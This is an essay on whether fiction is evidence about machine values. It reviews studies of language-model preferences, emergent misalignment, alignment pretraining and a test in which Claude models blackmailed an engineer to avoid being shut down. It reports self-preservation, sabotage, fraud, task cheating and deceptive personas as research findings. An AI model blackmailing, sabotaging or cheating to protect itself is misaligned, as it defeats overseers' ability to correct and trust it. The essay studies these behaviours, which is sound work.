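Yudkowsky thinks other people's fiction does the most harm by stopping us from using our own imaginations. The best defense of fiction is that it can also suggest possibilities we hadn't considered.

Suppose a reader assumes that a purely logical machine must either stop or adopt human ends, and gives each outcome a 50 percent chance. She then reads a story about a machine that understands every argument about meaning and goes on counting sand, and realizes that she had left this outcome out. After thinking about it, she gives it 40 percent and the other two 30 percent each. She hasn't made a mistake by lowering the chance of stopping by 20 points, even though the story isn't evidence, because it showed her that her list was incomplete. But she needs a reason other than the story for choosing 40 percent, such as the argument that an agent can have a goal without a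 justification for it. If she chose 40 percent because the story was vivid, she is again treating fiction as an observation.

Fiction can also expose an assumption we hadn't noticed. The pebble-sorters do this for readers who assume that a smarter mind would share their values. Writing a story can work even better than reading one, because a writer who has the sand counter despair must decide what it is disappointed about.

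This defense holds when the story adds a possibility or reveals an assumption, and the reader then judges it by other means. It is weaker for someone who has already seen a dozen films about machines in crisis, because another one adds nothing new. A large collection of films can also look more varied than it is, since writers tend to avoid the same dull outcomes. Few writers will suggest that the counter might work quietly until its battery fails, so we have to add that possibility ourselves. If Appel and Richter are right about the sleeper effect, recording where an idea came from is also useful, because in two weeks we may feel we have always known it.

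### A test for arguments from stories

Suppose someone says that a superintelligence would lose heart once it understood its task, and mentions the butter robot. The following questions work for this argument and for any other that relies on a story:

1. **What is left of the argument without the story?** Here it is the claim that a machine will despair if it learns that its purpose is trivial. Someone still has to give a reason to believe that.
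2. **Does the argument need the events to be likely, or only possible?** If they only have to be possible, look for contradictions in the story and skip the remaining questions.
3. **Would the writer have had a reason to write the same scene if real machines behaved differently?** A robot that passed the butter without comment wouldn't have been funny.
4. **How many of the story's details does the conclusion need, and how likely are they all to be true together?** The robot has to understand its purpose, care whether that purpose is important, have no other source of satisfaction and be unable to change how it feels. At 80 percent each, that is already down to about 41 percent.
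5. **Could the story have ended differently without any change to the machine?** If the robot could just as well have shrugged and passed the butter, the despair came from the writer.

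## What trained AI systems show about values and about stories

Nobody has built a purely logical agent to test, but researchers can test large language models, which will discuss Tolstoy, give moral advice and choose between outcomes. The sand counter has a goal and reasons about how to reach it, whereas a language model gets its values, or whatever makes it answer as if it had values, through training. In *pretraining*, it first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. In *post-training*, its developers then adjust it toward the conduct they want, for instance by reinforcing answers that people rate highly.

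A model that says cruelty is wrong may be repeating what people write or doing what its developers trained it to do. It may also have reached that conclusion by reasoning, but we can't tell from the answer. Similarly, a correct answer from a student who has seen the answer key is poor evidence that she can solve the problem.

### Whether values follow capability

If intelligent minds converge on the same final goals, we might expect language models to agree more as they become more capable. If the orthogonality thesis is true, developers should be able to train equally capable models to have different values.

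Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for values in 23 language models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot," and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer. A model doesn't always give the same answer, so they treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is then Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the fraction equals 1, and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time.

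These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences of the kind that cost Gustafsson's job candidate $60. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled sets of three options. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 percent of the time.

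Preferences seem to become more consistent as models become more capable. This fits both convergence and independence, since an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences about something as arbitrary as sand.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more similar utilities. This could be evidence for convergence, but they suspect that the cause is pretraining on overlapping data. If larger models learn more thoroughly from much the same text, they will agree more, whether or not intelligence leads to any particular values. A better test would use capable models trained on very different writing, but we have only human literature to train on. If Darwin's bee-people trained a model on their own literature and it concluded that sisters shouldn't kill their brothers, that would be strong evidence for convergence.

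Some of the values are also hard to see as progress toward moral truth. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They calculated the exchange rates between lives by fitting a curve U(N) = a·ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life is worth e^2.3, or about ten, American lives.

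In this formula, a small change in utilities can change the exchange rate a lot. If d rises by 0.9, the rate is about 2.5 times as high. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task. The order of the 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the exchange rates changed by a median factor of 2.47.

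They also had the models compare 15 countries on traits such as democracy and "better vibes." The task, such as writing for Reddit, made a significant difference in 37 percent of 300 tests, each of which compared one model's choices about one trait under two tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, changed its choices most often, in 33 of 60 tests, and the smallest model changed them least often, in 15 of 60. Five models are too few to establish that capable models are more changeable, but these results count against the idea that a capable model settles on one set of values and keeps it across tasks, as the sand counter would.

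### Whether the measured preferences are goals

A model might rank outcomes consistently without trying to bring any of them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first confirmed that the models had consistent preferences, which predicted about 94 percent of the choices set aside for checking. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Other language models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered.

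| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" against "skilled" in describing the model | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models did no better work for outcomes they had said they preferred. The 95 percent confidence interval for that comparison was 48.7 to 53.6 percent, which includes an even split. An appeal to do well improved their entries, so they could have done better. Their work got worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, so they did not always ignore what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid.

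The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed, or their training may have taught them to do good work whoever benefits. Even so, an agent that pursued its measured utilities should have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. If the rankings mostly describe how a model answers questions about preferences, agreement between models is weak evidence that their goals converge.

The same doubt applies to another finding by Mazeika and colleagues, that larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had reversed. This resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom expects, but the researchers say their results don't show that current models actively resist changes.

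### What retraining shows

Experiments that change a model's values give better evidence for independence. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted a model's preferences to match those of a simulated citizen assembly whose members were based on US census data. This made the model less politically biased, including in situations the adjustment didn't cover.

Training can also make values worse. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported *emergent misalignment*, in which a model given narrow further training on bad examples, such as insecure computer code, also starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. An AI is *misaligned* when its aims or conduct conflict with what people intend. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found this can also happen in realistic post-training.

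Emergent misalignment shows that a capable model can lose apparently good values without encountering any argument against them. It also suggests that some combinations of values are easier to produce than others. If training a model to write bad code also makes it give harmful advice, a developer can't adjust its values one at a time. Heylighen might have expected this, since he thinks values develop together with knowledge. But the orthogonality thesis also allows some combinations to be more common than others.

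Neither kind of experiment shows what a mind far more capable than ours would do. Someone who believes in convergence can say that it begins only at a level of intelligence these models haven't reached.

### Spiritual conversations and human expectations

Language models have come closest to V'Ger's question in conversations with one another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between Claude models that drift toward spiritual themes. Someone who expects intelligent minds to search for meaning might take this as confirmation.

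But people have written a great deal about spirituality, and a conversation between similar models can magnify a small tendency. If each reply were 5 percent more spiritual, on some scale, than the one before, the conversation would be more than four times as spiritual after 30 replies (1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3). This calculation only illustrates one possible cause, but the models could end up discussing the infinite this way without either having concluded that it needed a purpose, so the drift fits both convergence and independence.

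People may be inclined to see convergence in such behavior. Myers and Everett ran nine studies, with 3,895 participants in total, on what people expect of intelligent machines. In one study, participants read about either a man, Tom, or a machine, OmegaAI, who began with very low intelligence and became superhumanly intelligent after a breakthrough. Although the researchers explained that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve goals, participants still expected the more intelligent agent to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The increase was about 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom.

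These studies tested people, so they don't show whether intelligent machines really are more moral. Myers and Everett accept that, among current AI systems, more capable models tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training and say that capable models without it don't show the same agreement. If they are right, the correlation is weak evidence for convergence, because developers have improved capability and conduct at the same time.

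Capable models also continue to fail in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which some of the most advanced models sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents.

### Stories in the training data

Human writing includes many stories in which an AI turns on its makers. A language model might learn from these stories how AI behaves and act the same way. Researchers call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, calls it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

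The harmful text can also be nonfiction. Transformer quotes Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, which says that during training a model sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the model had trained on published transcripts of that research.

Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One learned from ordinary web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent nonhumans such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001*. The other two learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1 percent of the training data. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and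 the other's showed them behaving well. The documents included science fiction passages and film plots, as well as imitation research papers, news articles, lectures and textbook chapters.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. This question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a scenario about the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers had written documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and they kept the other 1,503 to test whether the effects would carry over to other situations.

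| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The positive documents had a large effect, even on questions that none of the documents covered, while the negative documents had a small effect that didn't extend to those questions. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so a score of 51 percent doesn't show that the model had developed a consistent preference for bad behavior.

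Removing discussion of AI also reduced misaligned choices, which suggests that ordinary text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed nonfiction as well as stories, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from removing the stories.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same post-training. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text made misaligned choices 34 percent of the time on the questions with matching documents. The model with positive documents made them 9 percent of the time, so it kept most of its advantage. The model with negative documents also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, perhaps because seeing many examples of bad behavior made that behavior easier to train away. However, some other ways of adding negative documents caused harm that lasted through post-training.

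This experiment also supports independence. After post-training, the models given positive documents averaged only 2 to 4 percentage points lower on seven ability tests than the model given ordinary text, yet they made very different choices on the alignment questions. But choosing between two written options isn't the same as acting, and the researchers used small models and trained them only once in each condition. The post-training also left out methods that leading developers now use, such as training models to reason through problems with checkable answers.

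### Whether the effect reaches larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then gave all three extensive reasoning training but no safety training, which might have hidden the documents' effects.

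On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the copy with positive documents did best and the one with negative documents did worst, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In more varied tests of conversation, both copies with extra documents did as well as or better than the one without. In one of these tests, which posed difficult decisions about human welfare, the copy with negative documents did better than the one with positive documents. When the models acted as agents, for instance on coding tasks they could complete only by cheating, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

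OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have helped by making alignment more prominent, however the AI in them behaved. If so, a story about a wicked machine could teach a model to recognize wickedness. This explanation is only a guess, though, and 340 million tokens (pieces of text) may have been too few for a lasting effect. Tice and colleagues did find that about 500 million tokens, added near the end of pretraining, worked nearly as well as ten times as many spread throughout. But their models were much smaller, so the same amount may not be enough for a larger one.

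### Claude and the blackmail test

In a 2025 test, some AI models, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, chose blackmail to avoid being shut down, a failure Anthropic has linked to science fiction. In one version of the test, an AI with the goal of serving American interests reads emails showing that a man named Kyle is about to have it wiped. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose.

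Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally encouraged such behavior. They concluded that the main problem was a gap in the training, which consisted mostly of conversations and gave Claude little practice in acting on its own. They think that in the unfamiliar situation Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved the way it had learned to expect an AI to behave. They write that it "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

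Their evidence supports part of this explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This suggests it was less likely to follow its safety training when playing a different character. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution (a statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI behaving admirably, none of which involved blackmail. In the most successful experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

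Good stories reduced blackmail, but that doesn't show that bad stories caused it. The researchers also trained Claude, without any stories about AI, to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, and its average rate of misconduct in three tests fell from 22 to about 1 percent. To show that science fiction was the cause, they would have to train a similar model without it and repeat the blackmail test. The filtered model in Tice and colleagues' study is the closest comparison, but its training data left out much more than science fiction, and the model was too small to act as an agent.

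Anthropic's public explanation was firmer than its technical one. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." That description covers news reports and papers about AI safety as well as fiction.

A reader who writes science fiction offered a different explanation in a comment on Transformer's article. He argued that fictional machines resist being switched off because resisting is reasonable given their goals, and that real ones may resist for the same reason. Claude models' reasoning for blackmail supports this explanation. In one case, the reasoning was that the model could no longer serve American interests if Kyle had it wiped, which is the instrumental reason for survival that Bostrom describes.

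However, an instrumental reason alone doesn't explain why the AI's name would make a difference, or why a model with the same goal refused to blackmail Kyle after training on ethical advice. Both explanations may be partly right. A model can work out that blackmail would serve its goal, while its training determines whether it acts on that conclusion.

The training worked best when it included reasons. When Claude learned from about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent, which shows that explanations make effective training data. A moral realist would hope that the reasons had persuaded Claude, but the researchers chose them and adjusted the model until it produced similar ones. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude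 would have found or accepted them without the training.

The blackmail scenario was fiction that Anthropic had written to be memorable. In a March 2026 post, the programmer Simon Willison quotes a member of the company's alignment team saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people." A dramatic scenario can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it is poor evidence of how often the model would try it in an ordinary office, especially if the model behaves differently when it recognizes that it is in a drama.

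### Reasons to think stories matter little

Some people have complained that scenarios like *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project, might cause the behavior they warn about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which appears to predate the study by Tice and colleagues, answers that post-training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant its developers trained it to be, and very little like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, an interest few fictional robots have. The group expects post-training to become even more important as developers use more computing power for it.

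It also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents saying that Claude often cheats on tasks. This made Claude cheat more, but even simple post-training aimed at its behavior mostly removed the tendency. One more scenario is also a tiny fraction of the text a model is trained on. If stories turned out to be harmful, developers could filter them out or add many stories about well-behaved machines.

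OpenAI found that reasoning training seemed to matter more than the documents did, which supports the claim about post-training. But Tice and colleagues found that the benefit of their positive documents survived post-training, which counts against it. Their results also show that adding such documents works, as the AI Futures Project had suggested it would if the problem was real.

The "drop in the ocean" argument holds for a single author, but a million writers who are each right that their own story makes no difference could still have an effect together. The AI Futures Project also has an interest in the answer, since it wants to keep publishing scenarios. Still, the evidence so far gives novelists little reason to stop writing.

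### When a machine acts out a story

Suppose hundreds of writers publish stories in which a sand-counting machine loses the will to continue, and a developer then trains a language model on them. When someone puts the model in charge of a real beach and tells it that it is a sand counter, it writes a moving farewell and stops. The model may be imitating the character in the stories, so its behavior doesn't show that the writers, who had no information about logical minds, were right about machines.

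The stories would then have caused the behavior without having been evidence for it. Someone who took the incident as proof that intelligent machines lose heart would still be making the mistake of generalizing from fictional evidence, because it would show only that a machine trained on those stories can behave like the character in them.

This also makes real machines less informative. In the earlier example, seeing a crisis in an engineers' test raised someone's belief in machine crises from 20 to about 69 percent, because a crisis was nine times as likely in machines prone to one (90 percent against 10). If training on the stories makes a machine act out a crisis 80 percent of the time even when its own reasoning would never lead to one, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. The same result then raises the belief from 20 to only about 22 percent.

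A calm machine can be just as hard to interpret. For one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues used about 12,000 stories that included examples of good "mental health," such as characters who set healthy boundaries and stay calm in difficult conversations. If a model trained on these stories replies calmly when told that its work is pointless, it may have learned to do so from the stories.

In a better experiment, researchers would remove stories about machines and meaning from a model's training data, give the model a dull task, and ask it what the task is for. Tice and colleagues have shown that researchers can filter training data on a large scale. But a model could also learn to despair from what people write about losing heart in their own work, so the researchers would have to remove books like Tolstoy's *A Confession* as well.
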